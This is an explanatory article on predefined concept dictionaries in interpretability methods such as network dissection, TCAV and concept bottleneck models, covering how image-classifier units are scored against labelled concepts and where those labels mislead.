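# Predefined concept dictionaries in network dissection, TCAV and concept bottleneck models

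## What it means to explain a network with a list of concepts

Concept-based explanation methods describe the inside of a neural network using ideas that people already have words for, such as "stripes", "airplane" or "bone spur". A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose coefficients, called weights, are learned from examples. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number it computes for a given input, but the numbers are not labeled with meanings. To supply meanings, someone draws up a list of concepts, then either searches a trained network for them or builds a new network around them.

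### Inside an image classifier

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a version of VGG-16, a standard design for image recognition, that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts, airfields and bedrooms. The network takes in a photograph as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels and produces a score for each kind of scene. The kind with the highest score is its answer. The network computes these scores with thirteen convolutional layers followed by three layers of a simpler type. A layer is one stage of the calculation, which turns the numbers from the previous stage into a new set for the next.

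Each convolutional layer consists of units, also called neurons, channels or filters. A unit applies the same small pattern of weights at every position of its input grid. At each position it produces a number, called its activation, which is high where the local patch fits the pattern. The grid of these activations is the unit's activation map. The maps get coarser from stage to stage. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 units, each with a 14 by 14 map, so it produces 512 × 14 × 14 = 100,352 activations for one photograph.

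Suppose that one of those 512 maps has high values wherever the photograph contains a tree and values near zero elsewhere. If the unit that produces this map is a tree detector, the network learned it without tree labels, because the training labels named only scenes. But the map alone is not enough to establish that the unit is a tree detector. The unit might respond to something that tends to appear with trees, or the later layers might not use its output. Bau and colleagues frame the question as whether the unit reflects a spurious correlation or has a causal role.

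Researchers can look for concepts in directions as well as in single units. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, defines a direction as "a linear combination of neurons in a layer". The 512 activations at one position of the grid can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. A direction *w* is another list of 512 numbers, and the activation along it is the weighted sum *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*a*₅₁₂. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Some methods flatten the whole layer, including all positions, into one list, and a direction in this example then has 100,352 entries.

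One reason to use combinations of units is that a single unit often responds strongly to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity, so naming it after one of them would be a mistake. The other reason is the linear representation hypothesis, a guess about how networks store information. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a concept corresponds to a direction, the weighted sum measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction to the activations shifts the network's behaviour to match. The hypothesis has a strong version, in which every concept works this way, and a weak version, in which only some do. A method that assigns one direction to each concept needs at least the weak version to hold for the concepts on its list.

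### The dictionary and three ways to use it

A concept dictionary is a list of concepts that people choose before the analysis, together with data that define each one. The data are necessary because a program can't compare an activation with the word "tree" alone. To define "tree", network dissection uses photographs in which people have outlined every tree, TCAV uses a folder of example images, and concept bottleneck models use a column of yes-or-no annotations.

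Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, describe concept-based methods in a single notation. A concept is a function *c* that assigns every possible input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). If *h*(*x*) denotes the activations that a chosen layer produces from an input *x*, then looking for the concept in that layer means looking for a function *e* of the activations alone such that *e*(*h*(*x*)) ≈ *c*(*x*). Nobody can write out *c* for "tree" over all possible photographs, so the dictionary supplies its values on a finite set of examples, and the rest have to be extrapolated.

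The most restrictive choice is to let *e* read only one existing unit. The dictionary is then used to label units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced this use in *Network Dissection* (2017). They gathered a broad set of images, called Broden, in which people had labelled the concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. They recorded how each unit responds to these images and scored how well its strongest responses line up with each concept. They then named each unit after the concept that fits it best, leaving the network unchanged.

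A looser choice lets *e* use all the units of the layer at once, so the dictionary defines directions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach with TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. To study stripes, an analyst collects some photographs of striped things and some random ones, then trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart using only the layer's activations. The trained classifier gives a direction that stands for "striped" in that layer. A classifier that predicts a concept from activations is called a probe, and it is usually linear. The dictionary can have just one entry, and the analyst can write it long after the network is trained. The concept need not appear in the network's labels or training images.

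The remaining use builds the dictionary into the network during training. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a term to the training objective that penalises each unit for departing from its assigned concept. The part of the network after that layer receives only these values. The value of the fifth unit is the model's estimate of the fifth concept, so there is no need to search for *e*. This method requires more labels, because every training example needs annotations for the concepts as well as the right answer.

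Koh and colleagues point out that searching a trained network for a concept fails if the network never learned it. A concept bottleneck model avoids this risk because it is trained directly on the listed concepts. However, a network trained only on its task can learn whatever helps with that task, whether or not it is on the list. This freedom matters to researchers who want to know what training produces without intervention.

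### Why human concepts, and what the translation leaves out

The case for human concepts starts from the needs of the people who use the explanation. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with the help of a model. She may want to know whether the model classified the joint space as too narrow, or whether its prediction would change if she told it that the x-ray showed a bone spur. Neither question is natural to express in terms of pixels. A saliency map, an older kind of explanation, highlights the pixels that most influenced a prediction. It shows her where in the image the evidence lies, but she has to guess what about that spot mattered.

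Kim and colleagues describe this geometrically. They place the state of a model in a vector space *E*ₘ, whose axes are things like pixel values and activations, and human thought in another space *E*ₕ, whose axes correspond to an unknown set of concepts that people can interpret. An interpretation is a function *g* from *E*ₘ to *E*ₕ, and if *g* is linear, they call this linear interpretability. They add that *g* "need not be perfect". It may fail to explain parts of the model's space, and it will unavoidably miss some human concepts.

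These two shortfalls are very different in weight. A scene classifier that has nothing corresponding to "inflation" or "regret" is no worse explained for it. The trouble is on the model's side, where something the network computes may have no image in the translation at all. In the linear case it is easy to see how much can go missing. A list of *k* concepts, each with its own direction, turns the *m* numbers of a layer into *k* readings:

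*g*(*z*) = (*w*₁·*z*, *w*₂·*z*, …, *w*ₖ·*z*)

If *k* is smaller than *m*, there are at least *m* − *k* dimensions along which the activations *z* can change by any amount without changing any reading. For the 512 activations at one position and a list of 100 concepts, that is at least 412 dimensions. Later layers may respond to these changes, but the translation would not show them. A longer list can give a reading along every dimension, but that does not ensure that each dimension has the right name.

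The function *g* also slightly idealizes the practice. It suggests that an interpreter takes whatever the network computes and then looks for the human equivalent. TCAV instead starts with a human concept, such as "striped", and looks for its counterpart in the network. Network dissection does start with the network's own units, but it can only label them with concepts from its dictionary.

Been Kim, the lead author of the TCAV paper, later became more pessimistic about how much human and machine concepts overlap. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) depict them as two partly overlapping sets, and they expect that even the shared concepts would turn out to differ on close inspection. Their example from outside the overlap is move 37 of the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled strong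 players, AlphaGo won, and the general idea behind the move, if there was one, still has no human name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words for such ideas.

One reply is that the gap will close by itself, since larger models trained on more data keep getting better at human tasks. Hewitt and colleagues answer that this trend holds only up to human level. A system that does what no person can do has, more or less by definition, something that people have not yet conceptualised. Another reply is that existing words suffice, because a long enough description can capture anything. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may exist, but argue that it would be too cumbersome to work with. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) goes further and uses the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that are effectively untranslatable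 into human ones. If networks contain many of these and depend on them, the project of interpretability may be fundamentally flawed, so the field has to bet that they are few or unimportant. Using a fixed dictionary requires a stronger bet. Its entries are mostly single words or short phrases, so it will miss even a concept that a paragraph of plain English could convey, because nobody put that paragraph on the list.

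### Four questions for any such method

The concepts in a predefined dictionary may be chosen by the compilers of an image collection, an analyst with a suspicion to check, or a medical profession with an established grading scheme, and this choice limits in advance what the method can find. The main alternative is a learned dictionary, in which an algorithm extracts recurring directions from the activations without using concept labels. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019), which presents an early discovery method, gives avoiding hand-labelled examples as a chief aim. Somebody still has to look at the inputs that activate each direction and decide what to call it. Kůr and colleagues prove guarantees about how well discovered concepts reproduce a network's outputs, but they note that whether the concepts mean anything to a person needs a separate test.

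Some of what a network represents may match nothing on the list. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that tracks an understandable concept will score badly if Broden lacks that concept. A low score can therefore mean either that the unit has no clear meaning or that the dictionary lacks the concept it tracks, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. Such omissions are harder to notice with TCAV, because it reports only on concepts that someone chose to test. A bottleneck model has no designated place for anything outside its list.

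When a unit or direction matches a concept, the next question is whether the network uses it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but Barez and colleagues warn that a layer can hold information that no later step of the computation uses. The usual test is ablation, which means removing the unit or direction and checking whether the network's predictions change. Ablating a unit means setting its output to zero without retraining or changing anything else. Ablating a direction *w* means subtracting from the activations *z* their component along *w*, which gives *z* − (*z*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²)*w*. If the predictions change, the network was relying on something that the ablation removed. If they do not, the network may not use the concept, or it may hold a second copy of it elsewhere.

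Finally, a variable may carry information that its name doesn't describe. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a language model whose activation tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the unit differs from what people mean by sentiment in systematic ways that the familiar word makes easy to overlook, though they don't think the label is a bad one. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), by Marconato, Passerini and Teso, states the general condition that a machine and a person can communicate through named concepts only if each name has the same meaning, or nearly the same, for both. Bottleneck models can break this condition in their own way, called concept leakage, when the value labelled "bone spur" also carries information about the x-ray that is unrelated to bone spurs.

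## Network dissection: scoring AlexNet's units against 1,197 labelled concepts

In 2017, Bau and colleagues ran their most detailed tests of network dissection on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units. They mainly used a copy trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene from Places205, a collection of 2.4 million images.

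### How Broden was assembled

Units in early layers tend to respond to simple things like colours, and units in later layers to objects, so the dictionary had to cover both. Because no existing collection did, Bau and colleagues merged five into Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which has about 63,000 images and six categories of concept.

| Category | Average images per concept | Concepts | Source of the labels |
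|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 491 | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |
| Part | 854 | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | Generated by a program |

Objects, parts and materials are labelled pixel by pixel, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

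The five collections used different vocabularies, so Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym and dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". They blocked 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car", and left out concepts with fewer than ten images. One pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" counts in Broden as "cat", "leg" and "black". Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give the total as 1,197 concepts in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended account of the method. The rows of the table add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.

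### From an activation map to a name

For each concept in turn, the scoring treats every unit as a detector of that concept and measures how well the unit outlines it.

1. Run every Broden image *x* through the network and record the activation map *A*ₖ(*x*) of unit *k*.
2. Pool the unit's activations over all positions in all images and find the threshold *T*ₖ that only the top 0.5% exceed. Each unit gets its own threshold, so a unit with generally small outputs is not at a disadvantage.
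3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image's labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new points with weighted averages of their neighbours.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches *T*ₖ. The marked region is *M*ₖ(*x*).
5. Compare *M*ₖ(*x*) with *L*꜀(*x*), the region that people labelled as concept *c*, and add up the pixels over the images:

IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*꜀(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*꜀(*x*)|

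The IoU, or intersection over union, is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The sums include only images that have at least one label in the same category as *c*, since an image without material labels, for example, can't be used to check whether the unit detects wood. A unit counts as a detector for *c* if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is named after the one with the highest IoU. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect, which Bau and colleagues call the number of unique detectors.

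Suppose a unit highlights 1,000,000 pixels across the image set, lamps cover 400,000, and 60,000 pixels are in both regions. The union is 1,000,000 + 400,000 − 60,000 = 1,340,000 pixels, and the IoU is 60,000 / 1,340,000, or about 4.5%. If no other concept scores higher, this unit counts as a lamp detector, even though only 6% of the area it highlights is lamp and it misses 85% of the lamp pixels.

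Keeping one name per unit also hides when a unit responds to more than one kind of thing. One unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, responds to horses and dogs, and a second responds to jets and white ellipsoids. The second unit's IoU for "airplane" is 0.144, well above the cut-off, but that score doesn't show that the unit also responds to ellipsoids.

### Which concepts can reach the cut-off

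The definition of the score limits which concepts a unit can match, however well it behaves. Let *u* be the share of all pixels that the unit highlights and *v* the share that the concept covers. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller region, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one, so

IoU ≤ min(*u*, *v*) / max(*u*, *v*)

With *u* at 0.5%, a concept that covers more than 0.5% / 0.04 = 12.5% of the pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04, even if every highlighted pixel belongs to it. A concept that covers less than 0.5% × 0.04 = 0.02% of the pixels cannot reach 0.04 either, even if all of its pixels are highlighted.

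This is arithmetic from the definition, not something anyone measured, and restricting the sums to images labelled in the same category alters the bounds. A unit highlights 0.5% of positions over all of Broden, but it may highlight 2% of the pixels in the images that have material labels. For materials its range would then run from 0.08% to 50%. Colours are the exception, because every pixel has a colour name and no image drops out. Eleven colours share all the pixels, so the average colour covers about 9% of them, and a perfect detector for it would score about 5.5%. For any colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels, no unit can qualify. (Interpolation shifts the 0.5% a little, so all these figures are approximate.)

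The same cut-off is also much stricter for common concepts than for rare ones. If the million highlighted pixels in the lamp example are 0.5% of the image set, lamps cover 0.2% of it. A unit that highlighted places at random would hit lamps 0.2% of the time, so the 6% in the example is thirty times the chance rate, and about 5.4% would have been enough to pass. For a concept that covers 10% of the pixels, a unit passes only if about 81% of its highlighted area belongs to the concept.

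Zhou and colleagues also tried thresholds other than 0.5%. A tighter threshold found fewer objects, while a looser one moved units towards general concepts such as colours and textures. At 0.5%, for example, one unit picks out paintings and another horses, but at looser settings the best label for both is "brown". The bounds partly explain this, because at 4%, the loosest setting Zhou and colleagues plot, the upper limit disappears and even the most common colour can win. They defend the tight threshold because it shows what is specific to each unit. That is reasonable, but it means the label describes only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations and leaves out the rest, which later layers also receive. The 0.04 cut-off matters less for comparisons between networks. Bau and colleagues report that moving it changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank.

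### How people rated the names

To check the names that network dissection gave to units, Bau and colleagues hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The human baseline came from an earlier study, in which three people wrote short phrases describing each unit's top image patches. Raters first judged whether these phrases fitted, and units whose phrases passed were classed as "interpretable". For each of those units, raters then saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, together with either a human phrase or the name from network dissection. They answered yes or no to whether the description fitted most of the patches, without knowing its source.

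| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases accepted | Network dissection names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The method does best in the last layer, where objects dominate, and worst in the first, conv1. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor conv1 result to the dictionary, whose colours and textures fit only a minority of the units there. The method still does poorly on textures in higher layers. Zhou and colleagues report that in conv5, raters accepted 39% of the method's names for texture units and 96% of the human phrases, compared with 75% and 90% for object units. Some disagreements are about the level of description, as with a conv4 unit that people described as "horizontal lines" and the method labelled "crosswalk".

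The 71% covers only the 194 units that people could name in the first place, so it does not measure how often a conv5 name is right. The design also cannot show when a name is too broad, because raters see only the images that activate a unit most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary unit that responds only to dogs and cats. "Animal" fits its top images as well as "pet" does, and raters never see the bears and flamingos that do not activate it. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also gives the reliance on top-activating inputs as one reason crowdsourced ratings of units are unreliable.

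IoU does not share this fault, because any pixels of the concept that the unit fails to highlight enlarge the union. On a set of six animal pictures, the imaginary unit's IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests and applied them to 18 measures. One test deletes half of a concept's labels at random, and the other adds as many false labels as there are true ones. A sound measure's score should fall in both cases. IoU was one of five measures that passed. Another of the five, plain correlation between activations and labels, was better at separating right names from wrong ones on units whose correct label the researchers already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. It scored 0.88 on average, against 0.81 for IoU, where 1 is perfect. The researchers suspect that cutting activations into "high" and "not high"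 discards useful information.

### Are single units special?

According to an influential earlier result, single units are no more meaningful than random combinations of units. If so, naming units would be arbitrary, since any direction in the layer's activation space would do as well. Bau and colleagues tested this by multiplying the 256 activations at each position of conv5 by a random 256 by 256 rotation matrix *Q*. Each of the 256 new values is a weighted sum of all the old ones, and they scored these sums against Broden as though each were a unit.

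The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. As they gradually rotated the space from its original position to *Q*, the count fell. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could first apply the inverse of *Q*, and the network's answers would then be the same. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the convolutional part of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and retrained the rest from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without.

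So how well a layer's units match human concepts is separate from how useful the layer is for classification. The experiment is good evidence that directions are not all equally interpretable, but it doesn't show that single units are the best ones. It compares units only with random directions, and a direction fitted to a concept could still match that concept better than any unit does.

The result also depends on how the layer is built. AlexNet passes each unit's output through ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that the only linear changes before ReLU that have an exact equivalent after it are reordering the units and rescaling them by positive factors. A general rotation has no such equivalent, so ReLU distinguishes the individual units from other directions.

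The rotation experiment was then repeated on newer networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs of objects in 1,000 classes. In a standard ResNet-50, the share of interpretable units fell with rotation, as in AlexNet. It stayed level in a ResNet-50 without ReLU on the examined outputs, and rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no ReLU at that point. These last two networks had far fewer interpretable units before rotation. Anyone who wants to name single units should therefore first check which function follows the layer.

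### What affects the number of detectors

Bau and colleagues compared networks by counting the unique detectors in each layer. In AlexNet, colour and texture detectors dominate conv1 and conv2, and most object and part detectors appear in conv5. ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later placed DenseNet-161 second. They concede that the measure may favour large networks, and when they divide by the number of units, VGG comes first. Widening conv5 in a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 units produced many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

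The number and kind of detectors also depend on how a network is trained. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than those trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street involves recognising several objects. Bau and colleagues also examined AlexNets trained without human labels, on tasks like reassembling shuffled image pieces or predicting a video's sound. These had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations to speed up training, considerably reduced the number of detectors, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

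When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their labels and 117 changed. One unit, for example, went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Of the 117, they judged that 47 still responded to a similar shape, 31 to a similar texture, 18 to similar colours and only 13 to a similar type of object. These similarities suggest that the original labels had captured only part of what the units were doing.

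### A segmentation model in place of Broden

With Broden, network dissection can only score units on images that people have labelled. In 2020 Bau and colleagues replaced the hand-drawn outlines with outlines from a segmentation model, a second network trained on labelled scenes to mark which pixels belong to which concept. They could then score units on any photographs. For VGG-16, trained on the 365 scene classes, they used held-out images from the same collection.

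The new list has 1,825 concepts. Most are parts, because each of the 335 object classes supplies four artificial parts: its top, bottom, left and right halves. Bau and colleagues kept the 4% cut-off but highlighted the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%, which moves the theoretical bounds to 0.04% and 25% of the pixels.

The 512 units of VGG-16's last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts: 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, units matched only 28 object classes but 25 parts, slightly more than in the last layer. Several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", had more than one unit. Unit 150 is an airplane detector with an IoU of 9.0%, although none of the network's 365 classes is "airplane". The nearest are places like "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", and photographs of those do not always contain a plane.

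However, the segmentation model also makes mistakes. Its outlines have an average IoU with human outlines of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A low score can now be due to the unit, the concept list or the segmentation model.

### Missing concepts and the choice of images

Zhou and colleagues give examples of the gaps in Broden that Bau and colleagues had warned about. The dictionary has no entry for "the corner of a room", which is hard to name in one word. It has "chair" but nothing as specific as the leg of a wooden stool, so a unit that detects only such legs overlaps too little with whole chairs to match that label. They add that the method misses concepts that several units represent jointly, and that enlarged maps may be misaligned by a few pixels. Longer lists and composed labels such as "water or river" only partly solve the first two problems.

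A unit's label also depends on the images used to illustrate the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 units of a scene classifier twice, once with the ADE images from Broden and once with the Pascal images. Some units got similar labels, such as "plant" and "potted plant", but 60 got very different ones. Unit 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE (IoU 0.069) and "horse" with Pascal (0.171). Unit 257 was labelled "tent" with one and "bus" with the other.

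Ramaswamy and colleagues found that when a unit gets different names from two image sets, the name from one set usually scores below 0.04 on the other, so the difference isn't simply due to units responding to both concepts. They recommend using images that resemble the network's training data. The 2020 version of network dissection does this, though its list of concepts is still fixed in advance.

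### Freiesleben's critique

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) that the result is weaker than it looks. He sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. It must be active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating it must change the concept's effect on the prediction. On the first condition, he objects that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 30%, and that the 0.04 cut-off has no stated justification. Coverage is also poor. In ResNet, the most interpretable architecture by the method's own measure, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts have a matching unit, while up to 37 units share the label "airplane".

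The best defence of the low scores is that IoU is a hard test for a unit that was never trained to outline concepts. If a concept covers 2% of the pixels and the unit highlights 0.5%, the unit scores at most 25%, which requires every highlighted pixel to fall within the concept. Even the segmentation model, which was trained to outline concepts, averages 23.4% on objects. A unit with a low IoU can also recognise its concept well. Unit 150 of VGG-16 has an IoU of 9.0%, and Bau and colleagues used a simple threshold on its peak activation to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on airplanes and on everything else, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

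That reply is a better defence of the measure than of the names. Suppose the unit is right 85.6% of the time on pictures both with and without airplanes. Since airplanes make up two of ImageNet's thousand classes, about 99 of every 100 ImageNet pictures above the threshold would show something else. A higher threshold would admit fewer false alarms but miss more airplanes. The unit predicts airplanes far better than chance, but "airplane detector" overstates how well. Such a name is even more misleading for a unit that barely passes 0.04 on a rare concept, as the lamp example shows.

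Freiesleben's figure for unmatched concepts, three quarters of the dictionary, is a weak objection on coverage. A scene classifier has no obvious need for a separate unit for each of 1,197 concepts, and 468 of those are scenes, whose labels fill the whole image. A unit that highlighted a tenth of every church photograph and nothing else would score only 10% for "church". His figure for units without a name is more serious, because these many units take part in the computation and the method doesn't describe what they do. The 37 airplane units could be near-copies, or they could respond to different views and parts of aircraft for which the dictionary has only one word, and their shared name doesn't show which. Testing his second condition requires ablation, because an overlap score cannot show what a unit contributes to a prediction.

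## Units that match nothing in the concept list

Network dissection leaves many units without a name, but published results usually give the number of matched concepts, not the number of unmatched units. For example, Bau and colleagues matched 93 concepts in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, but several of the layer's 512 units can share a concept, so readers can't tell from the count how many units match nothing.

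The clearest counts come from Bau and colleagues' AlexNet study, in which raters checked descriptions that other people had written in their own words. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) give figures for newer networks, including vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They labelled units with CLIP-Dissect, an automatic method explained below, and kept only labels that scored above the layer's average.

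| Network | Layer | Units without a label | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | conv1 | 39 of 96 (41%) | Raters rejected the description |
| AlexNet | conv2 | 130 of 256 (51%) | Same |
| AlexNet | conv3 | 137 of 384 (36%) | Same |
| AlexNet | conv4 | 126 of 384 (33%) | Same |
| AlexNet | conv5 | 62 of 256 (24%) | Same |
| ResNet-50 | First of five tested | 32 of 64 (50%) | CLIP-Dissect score below average |
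| ResNet-50 | Last of five tested | 1,155 of 2,048 (56%) | Same |
| Four vision transformers | Average layer | 437 to 459 of 768 (57–60%) | Same |

The last three rows give little information about the networks, because a cut-off at the average always discards about half of a layer. Dorszewski and colleagues also cite a user study of CLIP-Dissect in which 20–30% of units had no simple label, close to the 24% for AlexNet's conv5.

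The people who described AlexNet's units could write anything, so gaps in Broden cannot explain the 62 failures in conv5. Network dissection also failed on some of the other 194 units, where raters accepted only 71% of its names. If we read that percentage as a share of units, about 138 of the 256 units in conv5 have an automatic name that raters accepted, as do about 21 of the 96 in conv1.

### Possible reasons and how to test them

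| Why a unit may have no label | Test |
|---|---|
| The list lacks the concept | Label the suspected concept in new images and score the unit again |
| The concept is spread over several units | Fit a weighted sum of units to the concept and compare it with the best single unit on fresh images |
| The unit responds to several unrelated things | Sort its top images into groups and check that each kind of thing activates it alone |
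| The threshold hides the match | Score the weaker activations too |
| People have no word for what the unit tracks | Show people examples without a name and see whether they can predict its response to new images |

These reasons can overlap. A unit may also be partly noise, in which case nobody could predict its responses from examples either.

### Net2Vec: one concept, many units

A layer with a few hundred units cannot reserve one for everything that appears in photographs, so a network probably represents many things jointly. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Net2Vec*, measured this in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They kept Broden and network dissection's thresholds *T*ₖ, but for each concept they gave every unit *k* a weight *w*ₖ. The score at one position is

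*s* = Σ *w*ₖ · [*A*ₖ > *T*ₖ]

where the bracket is 1 if the unit's activation exceeds its threshold there and 0 otherwise. Positions with a positive score count as part of the concept. Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights on one set of images and computed the IoU on another. Network dissection is the special case in which one unit has weight 1 and the rest have 0.

Of the 682 concepts with pixel labels, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit on 91.6% in conv1 and 75.7% in conv5. Most of the exceptions were concepts with very few training images, or objects that cover less than 1% of a picture. A combination rarely needs the whole layer. In conv5, the results for materials and parts peaked at 8 units and those for objects at 16, though colours took 128.

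Different concepts can also share a unit. About 15% of the units in conv1 were each the best single match for 20 or more concepts, while many units in the later layers were the best match for none. Unit 66 in conv5 responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows.

Net2Vec is therefore good evidence that a concept without its own unit may still be present in the layer. It is less helpful with unlabeled units, because knowing that a unit contributes a little to forty concepts does not make it easier to describe.

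### Logical formulas over Broden concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the single unit and made the label more complex. They studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, which has 512 units, and joined Broden concepts with AND, OR and NOT. With about 1,200 concepts there are some 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, so they used beam search, which follows only the most promising candidates:

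1. Score every single concept by IoU, as in network dissection, and keep the best ten.
2. Extend each of the ten with every other concept, using each connective in turn. Score the results and keep the best ten.
3. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length, then return the best one.

The search produced "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for unit 483. These invented pixel counts show how such a formula could develop. Suppose the unit highlights 100,000 pixels and "water" covers 200,000, with 30,000 in common. The IoU is 30,000 / 270,000, or 11%. "River" adds 60,000 labelled pixels, of which the unit highlights 12,000, so the IoU becomes 42,000 / 318,000, or 13%. Suppose also that 120,000 of the labelled pixels are blue and the unit highlights only 4,000 of them. Excluding the blue pixels leaves 38,000 in common and a union of 202,000, which raises the IoU to 19%.

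A formula can also correct a misleading name. Network dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best formula with ten concepts has an IoU of 0.17. It includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields. The unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the single word that fitted best.

The mean IoU across the layer rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units and their ten-concept formulas by hand. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic.

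Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas with obviously related words, such as kinds of tower, and 10 detected a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that isn't blue. The other 28 had formulas whose words looked unrelated, although the images had something in common. For example, the objects in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. On this reading, the list lacked the right concept for these 28 units, about 22% of the sample.

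The line between these 28 units and the 40 polysemantic ones depends on what the inspector notices. Cradles, buses and fire escapes seem unrelated until someone spots the rails, so some of the 40 may track a common feature that nobody spotted. An inspector may also see a theme that the unit doesn't track, because people are good at finding a theme in any small set of pictures. Labelling vertical rails in new images and scoring the unit against those labels would help settle such a case.

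### Why longer formulas score higher

The best formula of up to ten concepts can never score below the best single concept, because the single concept is itself one of the options. It is also easy to find an addition that helps. Let *I* be the number of pixels that the unit's highlighted area shares with the formula's region, and *U* the size of their union. Adding "OR *c*" brings in *s* new labelled pixels, of which the unit highlights *o*. The new IoU is (*I* + *o*) / (*U* + *s* − *o*), which is an improvement whenever

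*o* / (*s* − *o*) > *I* / *U*

At the average single-concept IoU of 0.059, the unit needs to highlight only about 5.6% of the added area, so a search can add "OR bus" to a label even if the unit misses 94% of all bus pixels. Since a unit highlights 0.5% of positions overall, 5.6% does suggest some connection, but it might be a shared colour or a typical background. For a concept with only a dozen images, the overlap might be luck.

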